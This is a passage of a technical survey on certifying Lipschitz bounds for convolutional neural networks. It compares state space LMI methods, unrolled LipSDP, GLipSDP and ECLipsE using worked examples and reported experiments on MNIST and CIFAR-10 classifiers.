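which is smallest at λ = 4, where it equals 16. Separate storage therefore proves only g = 4, the product bound, even though it uses the slope constraint and the best possible multiplier.

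### What the cross term does

A frequency analysis explains the difference between 2 and 4. The multiplier λ is the same at every position, so only the sum of w(z − w) over the signal enters the proof. By Parseval's theorem, this sum is an average over frequencies. If F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two kernels, g is a valid bound as soon as the matrix with rows

(g², −λF₁(ω)*)  
(−λF₁(ω), 2λ − |F₂(ω)|²)

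is positive semidefinite at every frequency. This is the LipSDP matrix for one hidden neuron, with the kernels' Fourier transforms in place of the weights.

In the example, |F₁|² = 2 + 2cos ω and |F₂|² = 2 − 2cos ω. The determinant condition is

g²(2λ − 2 + 2cos ω) ≥ λ²(2 + 2cos ω).

For g = 2 and λ = 2, both sides equal 8 + 8cos ω, so the condition holds with equality at every frequency. With separate storage, the condition uses the maxima of |F₁|² and |F₂|², which are both 4 but occur at different frequencies, ω = 0 and ω = π. The condition becomes g²(2λ − 4) ≥ 4λ², and the smallest g that satisfies it for some λ is again 4. With the cross term, the proof uses the gains of both layers at the same frequency.

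The frequency condition also gives the bound of 2 without state space. The slope constraint holds for the sum over all frequencies, though not at each frequency separately, and the proof needs only the sum. In principle, someone who works with kernels could therefore test this matrix on a grid of frequencies, but the same multipliers would have to work at every frequency, including those between the grid points. In one dimension, the KYP lemma replaces all of these conditions with one LMI for the joint storage function. For networks, the strongest argument for state space over the kernel is that it turns a condition at infinitely many frequencies into a finite test that includes the activations.

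The argument depends on a storage function that covers all the layers jointly. The 2023 LMI of Gramlich and colleagues allows this because P₁ and P₂ are unrestricted matrices over the stacked states of all layers. The 2024 method of Pauli and colleagues uses a separate storage matrix for each layer so that each layer needs only one small LMI. On the two-layer example, this method cannot prove a bound below 4.

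Pauli and colleagues proved that splitting the LMI by layers loses nothing for fully connected networks. Those networks have no states, so splitting drops no cross terms. They add that the relation to the 2023 method "can be shown in a similar fashion", but the example rules out a general equivalence for joint storage. The LMI for several convolutional layers in their appendix also uses separate storage matrices.

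### Channels, pooling and fully connected layers

Even with separate storage, dissipativity can give a tighter bound than the product bound when a layer has several channels. The product bound uses only the norm of the signal between two layers, while a dissipativity proof can use a weighted energy Σ yᵀXy, where X is a positive semidefinite matrix with one row per channel.

For example, let the first layer map a channel u to the two channels y = (3u, u), and let the second layer output only the second channel. The layers' norms are √10 and 1, so the product bound is about 3.16. If X = diag(0, 1), the weighted energy between the layers, Σ yᵀXy, is the energy of u. The first layer then satisfies Σ yᵀXy ≤ ‖u‖², and the squared norm of the second layer's output is at most Σ yᵀXy. Combining the two inequalities gives a Lipschitz bound of 1, which is exact.

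The solver chooses X along with the other unknowns. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* describes these matrices as containing information about both the worst-case gain and the worst-case direction. Related work on control systems also finds that general weights help. *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design* (Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks inside observers, which are algorithms that estimate a system's hidden state from measurements. It reports that certificates based only on a Lipschitz constant are typically much more conservative than general quadratic ones, particularly when the system behaves very differently in different directions.

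Image classifiers usually end in fully connected layers, which have no position index and therefore no state. Gramlich and colleagues connect the two parts of the network with the same kind of weighted energy. The convolutional part must satisfy

Σ yᵀXy ≤ g²‖u‖²,

with the same X at every pixel. The fully connected part must satisfy a LipSDP inequality stating that its squared output norm is at most Σ yᵀXy. Together, these two conditions prove that g bounds the whole classifier. One SDP contains both, so the solver can choose the X that suits them best.

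Pooling layers fit the framework too. Average pooling over non-overlapping groups of ℓ numbers has Lipschitz constant 1/√ℓ. For instance, adding 1 to each of four numbers changes the input by 2 in norm but changes their mean by only 1. Maximum pooling, which keeps the largest number in each group, has constant 1 when the groups don't overlap. According to *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, the original LipSDP could not handle maximum pooling because the operation is nonlinear and has no unrolled matrix.

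For average pooling, the weight X can be any positive semidefinite matrix, because the pooling is linear and mixing the channels before or after it gives the same result. Maximum pooling treats each channel separately and does not commute with mixing, so X must be diagonal. A diagonal X cannot carry the information about combinations of channels that a full matrix would, so this information is lost at a maximum pooling layer.

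### Static and dynamic constraints

The slope constraint is the simplest case of an integral quadratic constraint (IQC). Megretski and Rantzer developed the general framework in the 1990s, building on work by Yakubovich and Zames. An IQC requires

Σ r[i]ᵀ M r[i] ≥ 0,

where M is a fixed symmetric matrix, the sum runs over the whole signal, and r is the output of a linear filter whose inputs are z and w. If the filter simply passes on its inputs, the IQC is static. A filter with memory makes it dynamic, so that it relates values at different positions. *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM* (2014) describes IQCs as a generalization of dissipativity that captures frequency-dependent properties.

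For a function without memory, such as ReLU, a static IQC is no weaker than a pointwise constraint. Virdis and colleagues argue that the IQC must hold for signals with a single entry, where it is the pointwise inequality. Published state space analyses of convolutional networks use static constraints of this kind, with the same multipliers at every position.

Static constraints leave out the fact that a layer applies the same activation function everywhere. They would still hold if each position had its own function with slopes between 0 and 1. The best-known constraints that use this fact are those with Zames–Falb multipliers. Let φ be a nondecreasing function with φ(0) = 0, and let G be its antiderivative with G(0) = 0. G is convex, so it lies above its tangents, which gives

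φ(z[i])(z[i] − z[i − 1]) ≥ G(z[i]) − G(z[i − 1]).

If the signal is zero before it starts and after it ends, the right-hand side telescopes to zero when we add up over all positions. Hence

Σ φ(z[i])(z[i] − z[i − 1]) ≥ 0.

The same argument works for shifts by any number of positions, and for combinations of shifts whose nonnegative weights add up to at most 1. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators* (2020) expresses such combinations as a convolution kernel. Using these combinations in the frequency condition above would let the multiplier depend on ω, within limits.

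Control theorists use dynamic IQCs to prove that feedback systems containing neural networks are stable. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) introduces a new family of dynamic IQCs for ReLU layers in recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back as inputs. This family includes all the dynamic IQCs for repeated slope-restricted functions, and a longer filter horizon never makes the resulting gain bound worse.

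However, a gain bound compares one signal with zero, whereas a Lipschitz bound compares two arbitrary signals, and the Zames–Falb inequality can fail for the differences between them. The counterexample to LipSDP-Network shows this if its two neurons become two neighbouring positions, with zeros everywhere else. The input differences (1.5, 1) and output differences (0, 1) then give a sum of −0.5. The inequality fails for the same reason as before, except that the ReLU's starting value now varies between positions instead of neurons.

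No published Lipschitz analysis of a convolutional network appears to use dynamic IQCs. In closely related work, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of signals in feedback loops that contain a neural network and an uncertain component. They use dynamic incremental IQCs for the uncertain component, which may represent time delays or unmodelled dynamics, but static diagonal constraints for the activations.

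The method of Wang and colleagues also shows how dynamic IQCs would fit into a state space proof. They add the filter's state to the state of the system, and the storage function covers both. The LMI then has the same form but more rows. For a convolutional network, the difficulty is to find dynamic constraints that remain valid for differences.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues give a complete set of incremental constraints for ReLU layers. If we group neighbouring positions into one, as for a strided layer, their ReLUs form a larger layer to which these constraints apply. The constraints could then link positions without assuming that the ReLUs start from the same value, but they are hard to check, and the LMI grows with the size of the group.

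## Which description gives the tighter bound

For images of one fixed size, LipSDP on the unrolled network is never looser than a state space bound that uses the same slope constraint. To see why, add up the robust dissipation inequality over all pixels. The stored energy drops out as before, which leaves

g²‖u‖² − ‖y‖² ≥ 2 Σ λₖ wₖ[i](zₖ[i] − wₖ[i])

for all values of u and w. This is the LipSDP inequality with the same multipliers at every pixel. Every state space proof is therefore also a LipSDP proof, and LipSDP has further proofs to choose from because its multipliers can vary. What remains to be settled is how large the difference is and how much computation it takes to gain it.

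### Experiments on single layers

Gramlich and colleagues drew 100 random 3 × 3 kernels with one input and one output channel, taking each weight from a standard normal distribution. They used five methods to bound the Lipschitz constant of each layer for images up to 50 pixels wide.

| Method | Image sizes covered | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the unrolled matrix | one | exact for that size |
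| LipSDP on the unrolled matrix | one | exact for that size |
| Roesser model, redundant realization | all | apparently exact for all sizes |
| Roesser model, small realization | all | looser |
| Fornasini-Marchesini model | all | loosest |

The first two methods agree because a single layer has no activations. Gramlich and colleagues estimated that the computation grows with the 11th power of the image width for LipSDP and the 8th power for the matrix norm, so doubling the width would multiply the work by about 2,000 and 256 respectively. The state space methods take the same time for every width.

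The comparison did not include the kernel-based Fourier formula, which is also exact for all sizes. The experiment is more useful for showing that three state space realizations of the same layer can give three different bounds.

### An experiment on a digit classifier

The second experiment used a ReLU network trained on MNIST, with a test error of 0.88%. It has two convolutional layers with five output channels each and kernels of 9 × 9 and 5 × 5, followed by fully connected layers with 50 and 10 neurons. LipSDP ran out of memory on the 28 × 28 images, so Gramlich and colleagues also tested a version for images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. By their count, the smaller version has 686 neurons, compared with 5,434 in the original.

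| Image size | Method | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | State space | 23.9 | 82.7 s |
| 14 × 14 | LipSDP, unrolled | 12.0 | 334 s |
| 14 × 14 | Norms of unrolled matrices | 43.0 | 0.01 s |
| 28 × 28 | State space | 18.9 | 1,550 s |
| 28 × 28 | LipSDP, unrolled | none | out of memory |
| 28 × 28 | Norms of unrolled matrices | 47.3 | 0.59 s |

On the small images, LipSDP took four times as long as the state space method and gave a bound half as large, which doubles every certified radius. On the full images, the norm-based bound was 2.5 times the state space bound. The networks for the small and full images differ, with 20 and 1,280 inputs to the first fully connected layer, so the drop from 23.9 to 18.9 does not show that the method gets tighter on larger images. Gramlich and colleagues reported no lower bounds, so the true constants could be well below all of these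 numbers.

The state space time rose almost twentyfold between the two sizes, even though the LMI for the convolutional layers does not depend on the image size. The increase comes from the fully connected part, whose LMI has a row for each of the 1,280 inputs.

### The gap in the two-dimensional LMI

The LMI for a single layer is exact in one dimension. In two dimensions it is sufficient for a bound but not necessary, because P must be block-diagonal, with separate storage for the vertical and horizontal states.

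A kernel with the two rows (1, 2, 1) and (1, −2, 1) shows how large this gap can be. For a wave with horizontal frequency ω, the first row has gain 2 + 2cos ω and the second has gain 2 − 2cos ω. The vertical frequency determines the relative phase of the two rows' outputs. When the outputs are in phase, the gains add to 4 for every ω, so the layer's norm is exactly 4.

The small realization stores one partial sum, x₁, and the two previous pixels of the row, s and t, where t is the nearer one. Let r₀ = u + 2t + s and r₁ = u − 2t + s be the results of applying the two kernel rows to the current image row. The layer passes r₁ down and outputs y = x₁ + r₀. If V₁ = p x₁², the dissipation inequality must hold for the worst possible x₁, which turns its terms in x₁ and y into −(p/(p − 1)) r₀². For a wave along the row, the horizontal storage cancels, and the inequality requires

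g² ≥ (p/(p − 1)) (2 + 2cos ω)² + p (2 − 2cos ω)².

At ω = 0 the right-hand side is 16p/(p − 1), and at ω = π it is 16p. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 2, where both equal 32, so g² ≥ 32. The LMI therefore cannot prove any bound below √32 ≈ 5.66, which is about 41% above the true norm. It attains this value with V₁ = 2x₁² and V₂ = 8s² + 24t².

The loss occurs because the same p must be used for all horizontal frequencies. If we could choose p separately for each ω, the minimum of the right-hand side over p would be 16 at every ω, and the bound would be 4. A 2 × 2 kernel with one channel has no such loss because both squared gains are linear in cos ω, so a single p is enough by the minimax theorem.

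Control engineers know this problem from the structured singular value, which for a given matrix is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest block-diagonal perturbation that makes a feedback loop singular. For a two-dimensional layer, the perturbation has three blocks: the row delay, repeated for every vertical state; the column delay, repeated for every horizontal state; and an unstructured block that connects the output back to the input. The layer's norm is below g exactly when the structured singular value of its system matrix, with the outputs divided by g, is below 1.

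The structured singular value is hard to compute, so engineers usually replace it with an upper bound that rescales the variables belonging to each block. Finding the best rescaling is the same as solving the LMI with block-diagonal P. The bound is always exact for one repeated block and one unstructured block. This is the one-dimensional case, and the exactness is another form of the KYP lemma. With two repeated blocks and an unstructured one, the bound can be too large, as in the example. *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014) studies how the structured singular value relates to this bound.

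### How the realization changes the bound

The excess in the example comes from the realization and not from the layer itself. Mixing the states within one direction changes nothing, because P adjusts to compensate. But the following realization, which also has one vertical and two horizontal states, gives the exact norm:

v[i₁ + 1, i₂] = (u − t)/2  
t[i₁, i₂ + 1] = u  
w[i₁, i₂ + 1] = (u + t)/2 − v  
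y = u + t + 2v + 2w.

Substituting the states into the last line gives back the kernel's six weights. With V₁ = 16v², V₂ = 8t² + 8w² and g = 4, the right-hand side of the dissipation inequality exceeds the left-hand side by

(u + t + 2v − 2w)²,

so the layer's norm is at most 4. In this realization the horizontal state w depends on the vertical state v, whereas the standard construction never feeds the vertical state into the horizontal one.

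This also explains why redundancy helped in the experiment on random kernels. The redundant realization stores only input pixels. The state v above is a combination of the pixels in its x₁, and t and w are combinations of the pixels in its x₂. The solver can therefore use the storage functions of either realization and choose whichever gives the lower bound. For a 3 × 3 kernel with one channel, the redundant realization has 12 states instead of 4. Four of the 12 are duplicates, and Gramlich and colleagues required the LMI to hold only when the duplicates agree, which leaves nine variables including the input.

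Every image kernel has a realization that gives the exact bound. *The classes of bivariate Schur and Herglotz matrix-valued rational functions* (Baran, Pikul and colleagues, 2026) covers rational functions of two complex variables whose norm is at most 1 when both variables lie inside the unit circle. Baran and colleagues state that each such function has a Roesser realization with finitely many states and a system matrix of norm at most 1. If we divide a kernel by its norm and apply this theorem, the LMI holds with P equal to the identity, so the bound is exact. If the kernel is real, the matrices can be real too. They trace the result to work by Kummert and Knese, and note that a step needed for several channels was completed only recently.

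The theorem guarantees that an exact realization exists but not that the redundant one always suffices. Gramlich and colleagues observed exactness only in experiments on 100 kernels. For the MNIST classifier, they used small realizations, which give looser bounds, so some of the difference between 23.9 and 12.0 may come from that choice.

Another way to close the gap is to keep the small realization and let the storage for one direction depend on the frequency in the other, as p would have to in the example. *On the solutions to complex parameter-dependent LMIs involved in the stability analysis* (2014) proves that a condition of this kind, with storage matrices that are polynomials in a complex parameter on the unit circle, is necessary and sufficient for the stability of Roesser models. Convolutions are always stable, so a Lipschitz analysis would need the corresponding result for gains.

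For videos and three-dimensional scans, extra states may not make the bound tight. Grinshpan, Kaliuzhnyi-Verbovetskyi and colleagues (2015) proved in *Matrix-valued Hermitian Positivstellensatz, lurking contractions, and contractive determinantal representations of stable polynomials* that a finite realization of norm at most 1 exists whenever the function's Agler norm is below 1. The Agler norm is the largest norm the function can take when commuting matrices or operators of norm below 1 replace its complex variables. With one or two variables, it equals the ordinary maximum over frequencies. With three or more, it can be larger, and then no realization makes the LMI bound equal to the true norm.

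### Finite images and shared weights

A bound for all image sizes is also too large for any particular size. If a layer applies the kernel (1, 1) to N pixels with zero padding and returns N outputs, its norm is

2cos(π/(2N + 1)).

This is 1.62 for N = 2, 1.978 for N = 10 and 1.997 for N = 28, while the state space bound is 2. The difference shrinks by a factor of about four each time N doubles, so the difference hardly matters for a short kernel on a real image.

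Padding also affects the result. On two pixels, the same kernel has norm 1.41 without padding, 1.62 with enough padding for two outputs, and 1.73 with full padding. In their 2024 paper on general architectures, Pauli and colleagues prove their bound for full padding. The bound also holds with less or no padding, but it then includes energy that the network never uses.

For a kernel almost as wide as the image, this can be a large part of the bound. A kernel of nine ones applied to 14 pixels without padding has a norm of about 6.5, compared with 9 for signals of unlimited length. In two dimensions, a 9 × 9 kernel of ones on a 14 × 14 image has a norm of about 42.5 instead of 81. Trained kernels are less extreme, but the first layer of the small MNIST network has the same dimensions and keeps 6 × 6 of the 22 × 22 pixels where its output can be nonzero. The second layer keeps 2 × 2 of 10 × 10.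 Gramlich and colleagues suspected that the large kernels were one reason LipSDP did so much better on this network.

They also suspected the transition to the fully connected layers. There, the state space method weights the channels with the same matrix X at every pixel, although a fully connected layer treats each pixel differently. For example, suppose a network applies the kernel (1, 1) with zero padding and its final layer uses only the first output pixel. That pixel equals the first input pixel, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The final layer requires X to be at least 1 at the first pixel, and therefore at every pixel, which raises the bound to 2. The unrolled version can give the unused pixels zero weight, which gives a bound of 1.

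Pauli and colleagues treat the finite-image error as a special case of these restrictions on the weights. Letting the weights vary by position would remove the error but make the LMIs much larger. On LeNet-5, a small classic image classifier, LipSDP applied to separate pieces of the unrolled network gave lower bounds than their own method applied to pieces. They attribute this difference to the same restrictions. Their layer-by-layer method can also lose the cross terms between layers.

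A classifier that ends in fully connected layers accepts only one image size, so a guarantee for all sizes has no value in itself. The reason to accept the looser bound here is that it takes less computation.

### Better constraints for the activations

Both LipSDP and the state space method replace each activation with a quadratic constraint, which allows input-output pairs that the activation never produces. Constraints that allow fewer of these pairs would therefore tighten both bounds.

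Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested how much their complete set of incremental constraints for ReLU tightens the Lipschitz bound. On a network with three inputs, two outputs and three ReLUs in two hidden layers, the usual slope constraints gave a bound of 1.2528 in 0.3 seconds, and the complete set gave 1.1817 in 3.6 seconds. The largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the new bound is exact to the digits shown and the usual one was 6% too high.

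The complete set requires 4ⁿ copositivity conditions for n ReLUs, or 64 for this network. Vahedi Noori and colleagues replaced each one with a condition that a solver can check, which requires the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. This does not reduce the number of conditions, so ten ReLUs would need about a million.

They also found a cheaper constraint that links two neurons:

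(z₁ − z₂)² + 2w₁w₂ ≥ 0.

If z₁ and z₂ have the same sign, so do w₁ and w₂, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs differ, w₁w₂ is at least z₁z₂, so the left-hand side is at least z₁² + z₂². The proof uses only the slope limits, so the two neurons can start from different values, unlike in the invalid constraints of LipSDP-Network, but adding constraints of this type did not improve the bound for the test network.

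Other activations need constraints of their own. GroupSort divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, because it returns the larger and the smaller value of each pair. Sorting never increases the distance between two inputs, so GroupSort has Lipschitz constant 1, but its outputs depend on several inputs and the slope constraint does not apply. One can write MaxMin with ReLUs as

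max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)  
min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a),

and then use LipSDP. The resulting bound for MaxMin alone is √2 instead of 1, because separate slope constraints do not record that the two ReLUs have opposite inputs.

Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, used a second property of sorting, which is that it preserves the sum of each group. If z and w are the differences before and after sorting one group, then for any λ ≥ 0 and any real γ,

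λ(‖z‖² − ‖w‖²) + γ((Σ zᵢ)² − (Σ wᵢ)²) ≥ 0.

The first bracket is never negative and the second is always zero. The solver can choose any γ, including a negative one, so it can give the sum of a group a different weight from the differences within it. The constraint also works at each pixel of a convolutional network in state space form.

Pauli and colleagues tested it on fully connected MaxMin networks trained on MNIST. The last column gives the largest gradient norm over 200,000 random inputs, which is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

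| Network | New constraint | MaxMin as ReLUs | Product bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units each | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 | 20.98 |
| 8 layers, 32 units each | 401 | 1,079 | 780 | 113 |
| 18 layers, 32 units each | 17,432 | not computed | 73,405 | 267 |

Rewriting MaxMin with ReLUs gave a worse bound than multiplying the layer norms. An SDP with an unsuitable constraint can therefore be slower and looser than the product bound. For the smallest network, a search over all possible sorting patterns gave an upper bound of 22.02, and the bound from the new constraint was within 3% of that. For the 18-layer network, the new bound is less than a quarter of the product bound but 65 times the lower bound.

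## Which description scales to larger networks

A state space LMI stays the same size when the image grows, but it grows with the depth of the network and especially with the number of channels. An unrolled LMI grows with all three. The size of network that either can handle also depends on how we divide the LMI and which algorithm solves it, and much recent work concerns those two choices.

### One-dimensional networks

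*Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* compared state space with unrolling on a network with three convolutional layers and random kernels of length 3. The number of channels rises from 1 at the input to 3, 5 and then 10. Unrolling gives 19 variables per position, so the LipSDP matrix has 285 rows for a signal with 15 entries and 1,900 rows for one with 100. The state space method needs three LMIs with 6, 14 and 25 rows, regardless of the signal's length.

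On short signals, LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer both gave smaller bounds than the state space method. Their computation time rose steeply with signal length, and the state space method outperformed LipSDP-Layer on signals with more than 15 entries. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for a whole layer, whereas the state space method uses one per channel, so either method can give the smaller bound.

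A second experiment used six networks of different widths, each combining convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers. The state space method gave bounds comparable to LipSDP's and clearly lower than the product bound, and it took far less time than LipSDP.

### One small LMI per layer

The one-dimensional method already used a separate LMI for each layer. GLipSDP, which Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer published in 2024, extends this idea to images and to more types of layer. For the difference between two signals after layer k, it uses the weighted energy introduced earlier,

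Vₖ = Σ yₖ[i]ᵀ Xₖ yₖ[i],

with a separate matrix Xₖ for each layer. At the input, X₀ = g²I, and at the output of the last layer, X is the identity. If every layer satisfies Vₖ₋₁ ≥ Vₖ, then

g²‖u‖² = V₀ ≥ V₁ ≥ V₂ ≥ … ≥ ‖y‖²,

so g is a Lipschitz bound for the network. Each inequality involves only one layer, and consecutive layers share only the matrix between them.

For a fully connected layer with weights W and a slope-restricted activation, Vₖ₋₁ ≥ Vₖ holds if some diagonal Λ makes the matrix with block rows

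(Xₖ₋₁, −WᵀΛ)  
(−ΛW, 2Λ − Xₖ)

positive semidefinite. A convolutional layer also needs a storage matrix P, and its LMI has the block rows

(P − AᵀPA, −AᵀPB, −CᵀΛ)  
(−BᵀPA, Xₖ₋₁ − BᵀPB, −DᵀΛ)  
(−ΛC, −ΛD, 2Λ − Xₖ).

A chain of single neurons with weights 2, 3 and 1 and a ReLU after each of the first two layers illustrates the recursion. The last layer requires X₂ ≥ 1. With X₂ = 1, the second layer requires X₁ ≥ 9λ²/(2λ − 1), which is smallest at λ = 1, where X₁ = 9. The first layer then requires g² ≥ 4λ²/(2λ − 9), which is smallest at λ = 9 and gives g = 6. This is just the product bound, because a single neuron has only one direction. With several neurons per layer, Xₖ is a matrix, and lowering it in one direction may require raising it in another, so the solver must choose all the matrices together.

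For fully connected networks, splitting LipSDP's large LMI in this way loses nothing. Pauli and colleagues prove this by removing the layers from the large quadratic form one at a time. In LipSDP each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so removing a layer changes only the terms of the next one, and Xₖ represents that change.

The same argument works for convolutional layers if each has its own storage matrix. A joint storage matrix adds terms that connect the states of distant layers, so the elimination can no longer be done layer by layer. Splitting the problem by layer therefore accounts for cancellation between channels at the same position, but not between positions. If we apply ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) at every pixel, as two 1 × 1 convolutions with a ReLU between them, GLipSDP returns the exact constant, 1. For the kernels (1, 1) and (1, −1), the cancellation is between neighbouring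 pixels, and GLipSDP cannot improve on the product bound of 4, although we can prove a bound of 2 with a joint storage matrix.

Joint storage requires far more unknowns than separate storage for each layer. A network of sixteen 3 × 3 layers with 16 channels each has 512 states per direction, so its two joint storage matrices contain 262,656 unknowns. Separate matrices for each layer contain 16,896 in total.

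### Pooling and residual connections

Average pooling multiplies every weighted energy by at most a known constant, so GLipSDP can leave the pooling layers out of the SDP and multiply the final bound by their Lipschitz constants. Each 2 × 2 average pooling layer halves the bound.

Maximum pooling is less convenient when the windows overlap. Residual networks often begin with 3 × 3 maximum pooling with a stride of 2, so some pixels belong to four windows. If such a pixel is the maximum of all four, changing it changes four outputs equally, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is 2 instead of 1.

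For a residual block, the simple bound is 1 plus the constant of the layers that the skip connection bypasses. An SDP can do better by including the skip connection in the LMI. Consider y = u − ReLU(u), which returns the negative part of its input and has Lipschitz constant 1. The simple bound is 2. If d is the difference between the inputs and w the difference between the ReLU's outputs, then

d² − (d − w)² = 2w(d − w) + w².

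The first term on the right is the slope constraint, so the right-hand side is never negative and the bound is 1.

For convolutional residual blocks there is a complication with centred kernels. Shifting a kernel to make it causal only shifts the layer's output, but in a residual block the skip connection must shift by the same amount. For example, the centred block

y[i] = u[i] − ½u[i − 1] − ½u[i + 1]

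doubles alternating signals and has norm 2. If we shift only the kernel, we get ½u[i] − ½u[i − 2], whose norm is 1, so the bound would be too low. The cure is to store the earlier input in the state and add it instead of the current one. The residual LMI in the appendix by Pauli and colleagues adds the current input, which is correct for blocks with causal kernels but not for a centred block after such a shift.

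### GLipSDP on image networks

Pauli and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST with 2, 4, 8 or 16 convolutional layers and 8, 16 or 32 channels. They analysed only the convolutional part, on signals of 14 × 14 pixels, using the commercial solver Mosek on a laptop. LipSDP on the unrolled network ran out of memory for every network except the smallest, with 2 layers and 8 channels. For that network, it gave a smaller bound than GLipSDP but took more than 5,000 times as long.

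CLipSDP, the 2023 state space method with one LMI for all the layers, gave the same bounds as GLipSDP. It was slightly slower for two layers, and the gap grew as the networks got deeper. The equal bounds don't show whether joint storage helps on trained networks, because they had to be equal if CLipSDP used separate storage for each layer, as in the 2024 paper's LMI for several layers. If it used joint storage, the cross terms did not tighten the bounds in these cases.

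For the 16-layer networks, Pauli and colleagues also varied how many layers each LMI covered, from one to all sixteen. The bound stayed the same, and many small LMIs took less time than a few large ones.

They then tested complete classifiers. In the table, "2C2F" means two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and 4C3F and 6C2F follow the same pattern. The two residual networks have 18 layers. "In pieces" means they bounded parts of the network separately and multiplied the bounds. Times in seconds are in brackets.

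| Network | GLipSDP, whole | GLipSDP, in pieces | LipSDP, in pieces | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 201.5 (126) | 237.8 (117) | 292.4 (17) | 423.7 |
| 2C2F, MNIST | 7.04 (909) | 10.46 (329) | 9.63 (7,344) | 16.06 |
| 4C3F, MNIST | out of memory | 5.6 × 10⁵ (2,659) | 1.3 × 10⁷ (638) | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| Fully connected residual, MNIST | 7,265 (59) | 59,040 (4) | 127,800 (1) | 443,500 |
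| Convolutional residual, MNIST | 3.6 × 10⁸ (98) | 6.1 × 10⁸ (36) | 9.8 × 10⁷ (77,471) | 7.8 × 10⁸ |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 3,183 (152) | 3,501 (97) | 3,135 (22) | 4,876 |
| 6C2F, CIFAR-10 | out of memory | 1.2 × 10⁷ (8,729) | none | 1.7 × 10⁷ |

The 2C2F network allows the most direct comparison because both methods split it at the same place. With that split, the state space bound was 9% higher than the unrolled one but took less than a twentieth of the time to compute. Analysing the whole network without the split lowered the state space bound by a third, which more than made up for the accuracy lost by using state space. On 4C3F, GLipSDP could analyse all four convolutional layers together, while LipSDP had to analyse each one separately and gave a bound 24 times as high.

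The fully connected residual network has no convolutions, but it shows how much the matrices Xₖ can contribute. Applying LipSDP to the two layers inside each block lowered the product bound from 443,500 to 127,800. Including the skip connections lowered it to 59,040, and connecting the blocks through the matrices Xₖ lowered it to 7,265.

On the convolutional residual network, GLipSDP improved on the product bound by only a factor of about 2. LipSDP gave a bound 3.7 times lower than GLipSDP's, even though it treated each block separately, but it took more than 21 hours, compared with 98 seconds for GLipSDP. Pauli and colleagues attribute the difference in the bounds to the two-dimensional state space representation. The missing cross terms may also contribute, since unrolled LipSDP can use cancellation across positions between the two convolutions of a block.

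A method can also process a network without certifying useful robustness. With a margin of 10, a Lipschitz bound of 3.6 × 10⁸ gives a certified radius of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, far less than one brightness level in one pixel. Even the lower LipSDP bound gives a radius of 7 × 10⁻⁸.

### The limit set by the number of channels

Mosek uses an interior-point method, which repeatedly solves a system of linear equations with one equation per unknown. For a 3 × 3 layer with c input and c output channels, the two storage matrices contain 2c(2c + 1) unknowns. With 64 channels, there are 16,512 unknowns, and a full matrix for the linear system takes about 2 GB. The last layers of ResNet-18 have 512 channels, so each would have 1,049,600 unknowns and the full matrix would take almost 9 TB.

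The memory a standard solver needs can grow with the fourth power of the number of channels. Image networks usually have the most channels in their later layers, where the image is smallest, so state space realizations have less of an advantage over unrolling in those layers.

### Solving one layer at a time

ECLipsE, a method from 2024, avoids solving for all layers together. It fixes X₀ = I at the input and moves forward through the network. For given multipliers Λ, the largest Xₖ that the fully connected LMI allows is

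Xₖ = 2Λ − ΛW Xₖ₋₁⁻¹ WᵀΛ.

ECLipsE chooses Λ by solving a small SDP that makes Xₖ large in the directions the next weight matrix acts on. At the last layer, given the matrix X from the previous layer, it finds the largest F for which X − FWᵀW is positive semidefinite. The Lipschitz bound is then 1/√F. The computation grows linearly with depth, but the method never revises an earlier choice, so its bound can be higher than LipSDP's.

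A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses the same multiplier λ for all neurons in a layer. The formula λ = 1/‖W Xₖ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵀ‖ makes the smallest eigenvalue of Xₖ as large as possible, and no SDP is necessary. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it gives λ = ½ and

X₁ with rows (¾, ¼) and (¼, ¾).

The output weights are (1, 1), so F = ½ and the bound is √2, compared with a product bound of 2 and a true constant of 1. ECLipsE itself sets λ = 1 and obtains the true constant.

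*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* derives a larger family of bounds that includes ECLipsE-Fast as a special case, and reports lower values in its experiments. A later extension, ECLipsE-Gen-Local (2026), bounds the Lipschitz constant on a chosen region of inputs. A ReLU that stays on throughout the region has slope 1, and one that stays off has slope 0. These narrower slope ranges tighten the bound. For certification, the region must contain the whole certified ball around the image, and each new region needs a new computation, which a global bound does not require.

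These methods work with the weight matrices of fully connected layers, so we must unroll a convolutional layer before using them. For a 16-channel layer on CIFAR-10 images, Xₖ has 16,384 rows and takes about 1 GB in single precision. ECLipsE-Fast can handle this size because it only inverts and multiplies matrices. For the first convolutional layer of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has 64 channels and 112 × 112 output pixels, Xₖ would have 802,816 rows and take about 2.6 TB.

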